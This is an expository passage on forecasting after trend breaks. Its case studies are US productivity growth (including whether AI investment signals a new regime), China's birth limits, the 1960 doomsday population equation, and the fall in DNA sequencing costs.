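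Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, the forecaster chooses the dates that minimize the total squared error. With 200 observations and three breaks, there are about 1.3 million combinations of dates, but a computer can find the best one quickly by reusing its results for shorter stretches of the data. Every extra break reduces the squared error, so the forecaster stops adding breaks when the improvement is no larger than chance would explain. Abdikhadir (2025) warns in *Modelling Nonstationary Time Series using Trend-Stationary Hypothesis* that standard stopping rules tend to accept too many breaks when neighboring errors are correlated. A search for a single break tends to miss breaks if growth speeds up and later slows again, because the two changes partly cancel.

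### How much new data a test needs

A test's chance of finding a break depends on the size of the break, the noise and the number of observations since the break. *Pre and Post Break Parameter Inference* (Elliott and Müller, 2008) puts the noise in quarterly American productivity growth at about 3 percentage points, at an annual rate. The table shows how much new data a 5 percent test needs, assuming this level of noise and 23 years of stable data before the break.

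| Change in annual growth | Date known, 50% chance of detection | Date known, 80% chance | Date unknown, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1 year | 2 years | about 3 years |
| 1.5 points | 5 years | 12 years | about 14 years |
| 0.75 points | 46 years | never | never |

The middle row is roughly the change in the 1990s. "Never" means that even unlimited new data would not be enough, because the average of the old data is too uncertain. Delays are similar for a technology with one observation a year. If solar prices had been falling 10 percent a year for 23 years and then began to fall 20 percent a year, a test for a break at the right date would need between eight and nine years of new data to have an even chance of detecting the change.

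Searches are especially poor at finding recent breaks. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013) point out in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* that searches usually exclude the last 5 to 15 percent of the sample. With 23 years of data from before the break and a 15 percent rule, the correct date stays outside the search until four years after the break. Andrews later designed a test for the end of the sample, which compares the latest run of errors, such as the last three years, with every earlier run of the same length.

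Finding a break and dating it are separate problems. For a single shift in an average, Bai's formula gives a 90 percent range that extends about 7.7 × (noise/shift)² observations on either side of the estimated date. For a 1.5-point change in productivity growth, that is 31 quarters, or nearly eight years. Hansen's search for a break in GDP put the most likely date at the end of 1980. Bai's method gave a range from 1979 to 1982, while another method, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave one from 1981 to the end of the data in 2011.

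### Monitoring as data arrive

A forecaster who repeats an ordinary test every quarter will eventually get a false alarm. If the forecaster runs twenty tests at the 5 percent level, adding the same amount of new data before each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25 percent.

Cumulative-sum (CUSUM) methods avoid this problem if their alarm boundaries allow for repeated checking. The forecaster divides each new forecast error by its usual size and adds it to a running total. If the trend has not changed, positive and negative errors mostly cancel and the total stays near zero. After a break, the errors tend to have the same sign, so the total drifts away from zero. The forecaster raises an alarm when the total crosses a boundary, which widens over time to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.

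In the productivity example, a 1.5-point rise adds 0.5 to the total each quarter on average, or 8 over four years. Chance alone would typically move the total by 4 in either direction over that time. But if the forecaster began monitoring ten years before the break, chance would typically move the total by 7.5 by the same point, which could easily hide the increase of 8.

*Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models* (Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues, 2005) applied several such methods to American productivity. *US Labor Productivity*, part of the documentation for the strucchange software, repeats the exercise for durable-goods manufacturers, treating 1964 to 1979 as the stable period. Monitoring from 1980 raises an alarm in August 1998 with one boundary and in May 2000 with another.

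Detecting a break may do little to improve the forecast. Eklund and colleagues waited a short time after each alarm, then gradually moved the weight from a model fitted to the full sample to one fitted only to the new data. This improved forecasts only slightly, both in simulations and on many British and American series. They preferred methods that don't require detecting a break, such as averaging forecasts from many estimation windows.

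### When a broken trend looks like a random walk

All these tests compare new data with a stable model of the past, but the forecaster may have the wrong model. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser found that most of the long American economic series they studied behaved like random walks, in which every shock has a permanent effect. Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that a series that fluctuates around a fixed trend with one or two breaks can also look like a random walk.

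Suppose output always returns quickly to its trend line, but the line itself drops once, halfway through the record. A single line fitted to the whole record will lie above the data for long stretches and below them for others. Under the standard test, these long runs of errors in the same direction count as evidence that shocks never fade. When Perron allowed for a drop in 1929 and a slower trend after 1973, many of the same series looked like ordinary fluctuations around a broken line.

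A fixed trend and a random walk can give very different forecasts. Suppose a recession leaves output 10 percent below its trend. If the trend is fixed and half of any gap closes each year, output will be only about 1 percent below trend after three years. Under a random walk, the expected gap is still 10 percent. With yearly shocks of 3 percent, the typical error twenty years ahead is 3.5 percent around a fixed trend and 13.4 percent for a random walk, even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly. The smaller figure holds only if the trend does not break again. If it breaks every few decades, long-range forecasts are nearly as uncertain as the random walk implies.

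Perron treated 1929 and 1973 as dates known in advance, although economists single them out partly because output changed so much then. Cheung (1994) reports that Christiano, and Zivot and Andrews, found more support for random walks once they allowed for the choice of date. The fixed trend with breaks can still forecast well. Abdikhadir's version, which also models seasonal patterns, was more accurate than six standard methods on 72 series from a forecasting competition. This uncertainty about the model makes every alarm less convincing to a forecaster watching for a change.

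### The American productivity revival

From 1996, American productivity grew about 1 percentage point a year faster than in the first half of the decade. According to Kahn and Rich's *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), newspapers were already reporting a dispute between optimists and skeptics by August 1997. The optimists thought computers had raised the trend. The skeptics also had a reasonable case, because productivity usually rises quickly in an economic recovery. As late as 2000, Robert Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle.

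Formal tests were slow to settle the dispute. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, applied the new methods to monthly productivity in durable goods manufacturing. The software documentation re-analyzes the same data, from 1947 to April 2001. The best single break is in December 1981, but the best pair is July 1965 and April 1991. A model with no break scores slightly better on a standard criterion that penalizes extra coefficients. The dates therefore depend heavily on how many breaks the forecaster assumes.

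Elliott and Müller studied the wider business sector, using 136 quarters of data from after the 1973 slowdown to about 2007. Growth was 1.1 points higher after the end of 1995 than before. The most likely break date was early 1997, yet their test could not reject a constant growth rate at the 5 percent level. Their 95 percent range for growth at the end of the sample was 2.0 to 3.4 percent. The revival was already over by then, and growth averaged less than 2.0 percent over the fifteen years to 2022. They had allowed for only one break, and the second was too recent to be obvious.

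The later slowdown was no easier to establish. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, found the data about five times as probable under a model with a break in productivity growth as under one without. A forecaster who had put the probability of a break at 50 percent would raise it to 84 percent, so some doubt would remain even a decade after the slowdown.

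### Adding wages and consumption

Kahn and Rich detected the revival sooner by using more series. In standard growth theory, a technology that permanently raises output per hour by 10 percent eventually raises hourly pay and consumption per hour by 10 percent too, but temporary disturbances and measurement errors affect the three series differently. If the errors were independent and equally large, averaging the three series would cut the data needed for detection to about a third. The actual errors are partly correlated, so the gain is smaller.

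Their model separates a shared long-run trend from a shared business cycle, identified partly from hours worked. The trend switches between a fast and a slow regime, as in Hamilton's model. With data up to the second quarter of 1998, the probability of the fast regime was 45 percent. It rose to 63 percent a quarter later and passed 90 percent in early 1999. Productivity data alone did not give decisive evidence of a switch.

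Kahn and Rich describe this as detection within one quarter, but they are comparing the model's estimate at the time with its estimate in hindsight. Measured from the acceleration in 1996 or 1997, the delay was closer to two years. They also used revised data and estimated the model's coefficients from a period that included the revival. The result also depends on the choice of series. When they measured output, pay and consumption per person instead of per hour, long swings in hours worked hid the difference between the regimes.

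The Cleveland Fed study is a fairer test because it applies an updated version of the model to the figures available in August of each year. The probability of the fast regime had clearly risen by 1998, and by 1999 it almost matched the estimate made with hindsight. After the 2005 slowdown, the probability had clearly fallen by 2006 and almost matched the hindsight estimate by 2007. The second result is more impressive because Kahn and Rich had built the model before the slowdown. However, the model's 2003 estimate of how long a fast regime lasts was 25 years on average, and the one it had just detected lasted about eight.

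The model has also produced false alarms, mostly around recessions and recoveries. In 2021 it signaled faster growth because the pandemic had distorted employment and output, and the signal faded the following year.

### A new productivity regime?

The current evidence is mixed. In November 2024 the Cleveland Fed's model gave a 41 percent probability of a fast-growth regime, though three months earlier it had still pointed to slow growth. The change came mainly from a revision of old data, which raised productivity growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year and growth in pay and consumption by more. The study estimates trend growth at 3.0 percent in the fast regime and 1.3 percent in the slow one, so a 41 percent probability implies an expected trend of 2.0 percent.

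In the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), a similar model gives a 57 percent probability of a fast-growth regime at the end of 2025 when it uses labor productivity, but only 21 percent when it uses total factor productivity. Total factor productivity compares output with all inputs, including equipment, so it does not rise merely because workers have more machines. The gap between the two measures opened during a surge of investment in AI and data centers.

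Economists disagree about how much weight to give the lower figure. The San Francisco Fed regards total factor productivity as the more fundamental source of growth. Kahn and Rich chose labor productivity because they see a lasting increase in equipment per worker as a symptom of technological progress. If they are right, the investment surge is evidence of a new regime, unless firms are overestimating what AI will do for them.

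The San Francisco Fed sees the 1990s as a reason for cautious optimism. When it gave the model data only up to 1997, both probabilities were rising and labor productivity gave the more hopeful signal, but neither was conclusive. However, the comparison relies on a single success. In the Cleveland Fed's model, the probability of a fast-growth regime also rose in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, but no sustained revival followed.

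Some forecasters are already estimating AI's effect on growth without waiting for the tests. Bank of Canada (2026) staff expect global potential output to grow just above 3 percent a year, as tariffs and aging populations partly offset a boost to productivity from AI. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune (2026), inferred a large contribution from AI because the output of information and communication companies had risen while their employment fell. The latest productivity data, up to the second quarter of 2026, are less dramatic. Growth has averaged 2.0 percent a year since 2016 and has been relatively high in the past couple of years, according to the American Action Forum.

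### Calling a break too early or too late

Recognizing a slowdown too late can be harmful. In the 1970s, American policymakers took years to realize that productivity growth had fallen. According to a widely held view, they overestimated how much the economy could produce and set interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

An early judgment turned out well in the 1990s. According to the Kenan Institute's *Balancing Growth and Inflation in an AI-Fueled Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve chair Alan Greenspan believed in the productivity gains before the evidence was conclusive and kept interest rates relatively low. The Fed raised rates later in the decade as the dot-com bubble grew. If the faster growth had been only a cyclical recovery, keeping rates low would have risked repeating the mistake of the 1970s.

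Both mistakes also make forecasts less accurate, since a false break leads forecasters to discard useful data and a missed one biases the forecast. In *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, Altansukh and Osborn (2021) suggest limiting the damage by averaging the forecasts from all plausible break dates, which gives the most weight to data that are clearly from the new regime. This method typically did well in simulations and in forecasting American productivity.

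A 5 percent significance test protects mainly against false alarms, but a late response may do more harm. If E is the loss from acting on a false break and L is the loss from ignoring a real one, acting has the lower expected loss when the probability of a break is above E/(E + L). If L is three times E, acting is better once that probability exceeds 25 percent, well before a test is likely to be conclusive.

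### When the date of the relief is known

A forecaster who knows when a constraint was removed doesn't need to search for the date of the break. In the productivity example, knowing the date shortens the wait for an even chance of detection from about fourteen years to five. Knowing the direction of the change would shorten it further, but removing a constraint doesn't guarantee faster growth. In the invented laboratory, output jumped and then grew more slowly than before.

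The lower threshold applies only if the forecaster chose the event without looking at the series. If people remember a new machine or a new law because growth picked up soon afterwards, they have already searched the data informally, and the higher threshold applies. Testing several events causes the same problem. Someone who tests ten unrelated events at the 5 percent level has a 40 percent chance of finding at least one false break.

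The date when the constraint is removed may also differ from the date when the trend changes. Elliott and Müller show that dating the break too late discards some new data but leaves the estimate of the new growth rate unbiased, while dating it too early mixes in observations from the old regime and pulls the estimate towards the old rate. If new machines take two years to install, it is safer to date the new regime from when they are running than from when they go on sale.

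## Whether the removed constraint was the one that held the trend: births and population

A forecaster who knows when a constraint was removed can still be wrong about whether it mattered. Laws are easy to see, so people readily blame them for trends that have other causes. China's limits on family size are a useful test because the government relaxed them in three steps and experts forecast the results.

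### China's birth limits

From about 1980 the Chinese government allowed most urban couples only one child. Many rural couples could have a second if the first was a girl, and ethnic minorities had looser limits. Couples who broke the rules paid fines that could exceed several years' income.

In November 2013 the government allowed couples to have a second child if one partner was an only child. About 11 million couples became eligible, and officials expected up to 2 million extra births a year. All couples could have two children from January 2016, and three from 2021.

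The most dramatic forecast came in 2014 from Zhai Zhenwu and colleagues at Renmin University, who considered what would happen if China immediately allowed every couple to have a second child. Around 150 million women had one child, and surveys suggested that most wanted another. The researchers assumed that those women would have their second child within a few years, and forecast nearly 50 million births in the peak year, about three times the number at the time. They used the forecast to argue for relaxing the limit gradually.

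Official forecasts for the 2016 change were lower, partly because half of the wives in the 90 million newly eligible couples were over 40. Even in its lowest scenario, the health commission projected just over 20 million births in 2017 and nearly 21 million in 2018. The rating agency Moody's thought the 2021 change was unlikely to affect the birth rate much, and in an online poll by the state news agency Xinhua, about 29,000 of 31,000 respondents said they would never consider having three children.

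The table gives the number of births officials first reported for each year. The figures from 2021 on are in Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026).

| Year | Births (millions) | Change in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 16.4 | Second child for more couples, from November |
| 2014 | 16.9 | |
| 2015 | 16.6 | |
| 2016 | 17.9 | Two children for all |
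| 2017 | 17.2 | |
| 2018 | 15.2 | |
| 2019 | 14.7 | |
| 2020 | 12.0 | |
| 2021 | 10.6 | Three children for all |
| 2022 | 9.6 | |
| 2023 | 9.0 | |
| 2024 | 9.5 | |
| 2025 | 7.9 | |

Births were 3 million below the lowest official scenario in 2017 and more than 5 million below it in 2018. Statisticians later raised the 2016 figure to about 18.8 million, but this hardly narrows the gap. CNN's *China records lowest birth rate ever in 2025* treats the rise in 2024 as an outlier. The rise followed a rush of weddings that couples had postponed during the pandemic, and 2024 was a Year of the Dragon, which many Chinese parents consider lucky.

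### What was holding births down

China's one-child limit had prevented some births. In 2017, second births rose by 1.6 million to 8.8 million, but first births, which the limit had always allowed, fell by 2.5 million.

One reason was that the number of women in their twenties was falling by almost 6 million a year. Fortune (2026) attributes the shrinking number of potential mothers partly to the one-child policy. Repealing the policy in 2015 could not increase the number of women born in the 1990s. People were also marrying later or not at all, and few Chinese children are born outside marriage. According to Caixin Global (2026), weddings fell from 13.5 million in 2013 to 6.1 million in 2024, when the fertility rate was 1.1 children per woman.

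In an official survey in 2015, about three quarters of parents who had one child and did not want another cited the cost, and some 60 percent said nobody could look after a second child. The government is now trying to loosen these constraints. 第一财经's *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026) reports that the number of childcare places grew by 16 percent in 2025 and that a childcare subsidy had reached 25 million people by July 2026.

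Ford (2026), in *China*, concluded in January 2026 that financial incentives had failed. That was too early to judge the national subsidy, which the government announced in July 2025, after nearly all of that year's babies had been conceived. Births in 2026 will provide the first real evidence of its effect.

### Three tests of whether a constraint binds

When a constraint binds, people usually pay or queue to get past it. Chinese couples paid about 20 billion yuan in fines for unauthorized births in 24 provinces in 2012, so the limit mattered to some of them. But fines show only what the most determined couples would pay. Applications for permission were more informative. By August 2015, about 20 months after the limit was first relaxed, 1.7 million of the 11 million eligible couples (15 percent) had applied, although in a 2013 survey about 60 percent of couples in this group with one child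 had said they wanted a second.

The survey put the average ideal family at 1.93 children, below the roughly 2.1 that keep a population constant in the long run, which was a sign that any boom would be temporary. But stated wishes were a poor guide to the boom's size because they left out the cost of having children.

A forecaster can also look at people who were not subject to the constraint. From 1985, Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, allowed couples to have two children if they married late and waited before having the second. Its population grew 20.7 percent between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, compared with 25.5 percent nationally. A survey in Jiangsu province in 2006 and 2007 found that many women already allowed a second child neither had one nor planned to. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore had no legal limit, and their fertility in 2013 was between 1.0 and 1.2 children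 per woman.

Each comparison had a weakness. The four Asian economies were richer than China, and exempt couples in China lived among small families, which may have influenced how many children they wanted. Officials also distrusted the low fertility rate of 1.18 children per woman that the 2010 census implied. They assumed that families had hidden children from the census takers and used a figure of about 1.6 instead.

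The third test is a partial relaxation, which the government had carried out in 2013. Of the 90 million couples who became eligible in 2016, about 36 million had a wife no older than 35. If 15 percent of these younger couples had applied within twenty months, as in the 2013 relaxation, 5.5 million would have applied, or about 3.3 million a year. Adding one birth for each of these couples to the 2015 total gives roughly 20 million births a year.

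This calculation rules out a boom of 50 million, but its result is close to the official forecast and wrong for the same reason. It estimates how many couples will have the extra child they are now allowed, but holds first births constant. A forecaster also needed a separate count of young women, which was easy to get because all the potential mothers of 2017 were already alive.

### A curve that reached infinity

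In China, loosening the limits on births did too little to reverse their decline. World population is a stranger case, because loosening the constraint that had kept it low for most of history eventually slowed its growth.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years:

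N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, population is nearly proportional to one divided by the time left before late 2026, so halving the time left roughly doubles the population. With 100 years to go, the next doubling takes about 50 years, the one after that about 25, and infinitely many doublings fit in before the final date. An exponential curve always takes the same time to double and never reaches infinity.

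The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years from the population figures of his time, and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the uncertainty was 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

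Later data make the early fit look worse. The formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, but a table in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) lists an estimate of 170 million. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds that a hyperbola of this kind fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000.

The next table compares the formula with actual population, using Kremer's figures up to 1990 and United Nations figures after that. Growth is the yearly average over the following ten years.

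| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 4.6% | 1.3% |

According to *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026), the equation beat most demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s and began to fail around 1993, when the actual population fell below the curve. Growth rates had diverged years earlier. On the curve, growth has to keep speeding up, but actual growth peaked in the 1960s. Population stayed close to the curve for another three decades largely because it had started above it and took that long to fall below it. For 2020, the formula gave more than 25 billion people, according to Newkey-Burden's *Why scientists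 in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), but the actual number was under 8 billion.

Yakovenko has replaced the hyperbola with a curve that peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 instead of rising to infinity. World population is already around 8.3 billion (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*). The new curve fits the slowdown after 2000 well, but it doesn't explain why people have fewer children.

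### Kremer's mechanism

Von Foerster and his colleagues thought population growth accelerated because people who can communicate and cooperate become better at overcoming natural dangers as their numbers grow. The economist Michael Kremer turned a similar idea into a model with two parts.

The first part comes from Thomas Malthus. Land is fixed, so adding people lowers income per person, and population grows or shrinks until income is just enough to keep it constant. Better technology allows more people to live at that income. If y is income per person, A the level of technology, p the population and α the share of output that goes to everything except land, then

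y = A/p^(1−α)

Kremer suggests about one third as a generous estimate of land's share, 1 − α. At that share, with income held constant, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports 3 percent more people.

The second part is that more people have more ideas. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population:

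growth rate of A = gp

Here g is research productivity per person. Putting the two parts together gives

growth rate of p = gp/(1 − α)

Population therefore grows faster the larger it is, so its growth follows a hyperbola. In Kremer's data, which start a million years ago, each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher, and population alone explained 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

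A rising curve can have many causes, so Kremer's other test is more informative. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another. If the theory is right, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have developed technology faster. By 1500, the connected region of Europe, Asia and Africa was far ahead of the Americas in technology, and the Americas were ahead of Australia. This order fits the theory, but there are only a handful of regions, and they also differed in other ways, such as the animals and plants available for farming.

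### Why growth slowed

In the simple model, population adjusts immediately to whatever technology can support, but real families need time to have children. When technology improves by 0.1 percent a year, population needs to grow by only 0.3 percent a year to absorb the gain, and income stays near subsistence. When technology improves by 1 percent a year, population would have to grow by 3 percent. World population has never grown much faster than 2 percent a year, so income per person rises.

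At first, higher income speeds up population growth because better-fed people live longer. Above some level, Kremer assumes, it slows growth because families choose to have fewer children. When wages are high, parents give up more pay for each hour of childcare, especially women who could otherwise be earning, and they spend more on educating each child. Food was the binding constraint on population growth for most of history, but as it became more plentiful, the number of children parents wanted became the constraint instead.

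In Kremer's full model, population growth accelerates and then declines, as it did in the historical record. But he published the model in 1993, three decades after growth had peaked, and took the link between high income and small families from existing evidence, so the model explains the decline but did not forecast it.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1960

Cohen, quoted by Gibbs, objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the criticism is unfair to the paper, which called for roughly halving the birth rate and suggested taxes on large families as one method. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was a tongue-in-cheek warning against relying on past data when people can react. The global birth rate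 has since halved, mostly without such taxes.

Someone modelling the mechanism in 1960 would have had good reason to expect this, because the people with the most food were having the fewest children. In Britain, families had shrunk from about five children to two between the 1870s and the 1930s, while wages rose. Japan's fertility had fallen from 4.5 to 2.0 in the ten years to 1957. Demographers such as Frank Notestein had already described how death rates fall first and birth rates follow, and called this the demographic transition.

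There were also reasons for doubt. No large, poor country had yet gone through such a fall, and the United States was at the height of a baby boom. Even the highest of three official American population projections made in 1950 slightly underestimated the next decade's growth, according to *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*. Economic theory was also little help. In 1960 the economist Gary Becker argued that richer parents should, other things equal, want somewhat more children, and that they had fewer mainly because they knew more about contraception.

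In 1958 the United Nations published a medium projection of 6.3 billion people in 2000, assuming that high birth rates would eventually fall. The actual figure was about 6.2 billion, though errors in the assumed birth and death rates partly canceled out. So a careful forecaster could have expected fertility to fall but would have had to guess when, and a twenty-year delay in the poorer countries would have added billions of people.

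Rejecting the end of the hyperbola required much less knowledge. Even countries with very large families rarely have more than about 50 births a year for every 1,000 people, so world population cannot grow much faster than 5 percent a year even if nobody dies. The growth rate given by the formula passes 5 percent in 2007.

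## Whether the trend jumps, steepens or flattens: DNA sequencing costs

China's birth limits were preventing few births by the time the government relaxed them, but the constraint removed in DNA sequencing had clearly been keeping costs high. Large American laboratories switched to a new kind of machine around the start of 2008, and over the next four years the cost of reading a human genome fell more than 900-fold. During the fall, forecasters could not tell whether it was a one-time drop, a lasting shift to faster decline, or a drop that would be followed by slower progress.

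### How sequencing became cheap

The Human Genome Project used Sanger sequencing. A laboratory copies a piece of DNA many times, and a chemical stops each copy at a random base and labels it with a color that identifies the base. An instrument then pulls the copies through a thin glass capillary, which sorts them by length, and the colors appear in the order of the sequence. Each capillary reads one piece of 500 to 600 bases at a time, and the standard machine had 96 of them.

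Laboratories read each part of the genome several times because machines make mistakes and the pieces come from random places. Coverage is the average number of times each part is read. Sixfold coverage of 3 billion bases takes about 33 million Sanger reads, which cost about 22 cents each in late 2007. Automation had made the reads cheaper, but each one still needed its own sample, reaction and capillary run.

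Massively parallel sequencing removed that limit. It fixes millions of DNA fragments to one surface, copies each into a small cluster, and adds one base at a time to all the clusters at once. After each step, a camera photographs the surface to record which base each cluster has added. Millions of reads therefore share one set of chemicals and one series of photographs. In late 2011 a dollar bought more than 100,000 reads, compared with about five in 2007, although the new reads were only about 100 bases long.

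### Costs before, during and after the fall

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) collected costs from the sequencing centers it funded. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, lists these costs from 2001. Its last entry is $562, for May 2022, but some entries after 2015 appear to have the wrong dates. The table below therefore ends with the institute's 2022 figure of $525, as given in DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*.

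| Period | Cost per genome at start | At end | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 – October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 35% |
| October 2007 – October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 82% |
| October 2011 – April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 16% |
| April – October 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 70% in six months |
| October 2015 – May 2022 | $1,245 | $525 | 12% |

More recent figures are suppliers' prices, which cover less than the institute's costs did. Illumina (2025), the largest supplier, puts the price of sequencing a genome at $1,000 in 2015 and about $200 in August 2025, a fall of 15 percent a year. Ultima Genomics (2026), a competitor, announced a $60 genome in October 2026. It had offered one for $100 in 2022, so its price has fallen by about 12 percent a year.

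If the trend from before 2008 had continued, a genome would have cost $1.3 million in October 2011 and about $14,000 in May 2022. The actual cost was lower by a factor of 168 in 2011 but only 27 in 2022. Costs therefore dropped and then fell more slowly than the old trend, as in the invented laboratory, except that the drop took four years instead of one night. If costs keep falling at the rate since 2015, the old trend would reach the actual cost around 2033.

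### How much of the break is a change of measurement

NHGRI changed how it estimated the cost of a genome at the same time as the centers changed machines. The estimate multiplies the cost per million bases of raw sequence by the amount of sequence a human genome would require. NHGRI assumed sixfold coverage for Sanger sequencing, tenfold for the machines in the January 2008 figure and 30-fold after that, because short reads are harder to piece together.

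This change makes the break look smaller. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a million bases fell 26-fold, from $397 to $15, while the cost per genome fell only fivefold. If coverage had stayed sixfold, the April cost per genome would have been about $270,000 instead of $1.35 million.

Another change has the opposite effect and makes the fall look steeper. From 2008 the figures describe re-sequencing, in which a computer matches short reads to the existing reference genome. Building a genome from scratch would have needed more coverage. If it had needed three times as much, the cost would still have fallen by 76 percent a year from 2007 to 2011. The break would disappear only if the later costs were too low by a factor of 168.

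The drop also looks sudden partly because the institute's estimates reflect when the large centers switched to the new machines. These machines had been on sale since 2005, but the institute included none of them until January 2008. In 2007 a team sequenced James Watson's genome for $1 million to $2 million, according to Physics Today's *IPF 2010* (2010), while the institute's estimate that year was between $7 million and $9 million.

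The earlier slope, a fall of 35 percent a year, may be slightly too steep. After the Human Genome Project ended, the institute stopped counting some development costs, and its cost figure halved between October 2003 and April 2004. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the accounting change. From April 2004 to October 2007, costs fell by 26 percent a year, so progress after 2011 was slower than before the break, but perhaps not by much.

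The series leaves out quality checks, computers for analysis and most of the analysis itself. This matters little for the cost of sequencing, but a lot for anyone using the curve to forecast what sequencing will make possible.

### Forecasts made before and during the fall

The early forecasts were for the cost of the whole Human Genome Project. Scientists at a 1985 workshop expected it to cost about $100 million. By 1988 the National Academy of Sciences was proposing $200 million a year for fifteen years, or $3 billion in total. The project finished in thirteen years for $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The $3 billion forecast was accurate, but it was also a budget that the managers worked to meet.

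In 2004 the institute began funding new sequencing methods, with targets of a $100,000 genome by 2009 and a $1,000 genome by 2014. Extending the Sanger trend would have put both targets far out of reach. The institute's figure for the cost of a genome reached $108,000 in July 2009. Illumina dates its own $1,000 genome to 2015, and the institute's broader measure first fell below $1,000 in 2019.

By October 2010, expectations had adjusted to the faster pace. Physics Today estimated that costs were falling tenfold a year and reported a prediction by Illumina's Suzanne Wakelin that the $1,000 genome would arrive within a couple of years. The institute's figure was then $29,000. A tenfold yearly fall would have brought it below $300 by October 2012, but the actual cost that month was $6,618.

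The same article cited a count of 2,700 completed human genomes and an expected total of more than 30,000 by the end of 2011. If the number had kept growing tenfold a year, it would have reached 270 million in 2015. The actual figure was about 250,000, and that included many exomes, the 1 or 2 percent of the genome that contains instructions for proteins.

### The 2015 projection of genomes sequenced

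The figure of 250,000 comes from Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data*, who wanted to know how much storage and computing genomics would need by 2025. They estimated that the world's sequencing machines could produce 35 million billion bases a year, and that the total amount of sequence had doubled about every seven months over the previous decade. They then projected growth using three doubling times: the same seven months, Illumina's estimate of twelve months, and eighteen months, which they equated with Moore's law.

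The last column of the table applies these rates to the 250,000 human genomes.

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Human genomes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 145,000-fold | 36 billion |
| 12 months | 1,024-fold | 256 million |
| 18 months | 102-fold | 25 million |

The fastest curve would require sequencing everyone on Earth more than four times, so Stephens and colleagues estimated the number of people from demand. Countries including England, Saudi Arabia, the United States and China were planning to sequence between 100,000 and a million people each. Stephens and colleagues thought that as many as a quarter of people in developed countries, and half that share elsewhere, might have their genomes sequenced by 2025, a distribution they compared to that of Internet users. They projected between 100 million and 2 billion genomes. They described this as growth of four to five orders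 of magnitude, but from 250,000 genomes the increase would be 400-fold to 8,000-fold.

Nobody keeps a complete count for 2025 of people with a sequenced exome or genome. Wright, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) put it at "many millions" in *The average individual genome*. They analysed the two largest research collections of whole genomes available to them, UK Biobank (490,541 people) and the American program All of Us (414,830). House, Gaentzsch and Rickwood, in *The Evolving Global Landscape of Genomic Initiatives*, list 2 million exomes at the drug company Regeneron and 802,000 people in the Emirati Genome Programme. Vanderbilt University Medical Center describes a drug-research alliance with a further 250,000 genomes.

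These five collections add up to about 4 million, with some people counted twice. Hospital tests and smaller projects add more, so a total between 5 million and 20 million is plausible. A 2020 forecast from IQVIA, a health data company, gives a rough ceiling of 52 million "genomes analyzed" by 2025, but this includes genotyping, a cheaper test that checks only selected positions. *The 1% gift to humanity*, a proposal for a second Human Genome Project, treats 80 million genomes as a future goal.

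The 2015 projection was therefore probably 5 to 20 times too high at its low end and at least 100 times too high at its high end. A total of 5 million to 20 million implies a doubling time of 19 to 28 months, longer than that of the slowest of the three curves.

The seven-month doubling was a poor basis for a forecast because it was measured over a decade that included the collapse in costs from 2008 to 2011. By early 2015 costs had been falling slowly for three years. Stephens and colleagues recognized that sequencing hundreds of millions of people would require costs to fall another tenfold to a hundredfold or more. Illumina's price fell only fivefold by 2025. Health services also had to want the results and be able to use them.

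### Why the fall slowed

A new technology often improves slowly while engineers develop it, then quickly, and then slowly again as it nears its limits. Muir, Li and colleagues (2016), in *The real cost of sequencing*, argue that a long steady trend is often a series of these S-shaped curves, each from a different technology. In hard drives, five successive technologies produced two and a half decades of steady improvement. On this account, sequencing costs fell fast while massively parallel machines were new, then fell more slowly as the machines matured. The account explains the shape of the cost curve well, but it cannot predict when the next technology will arrive.

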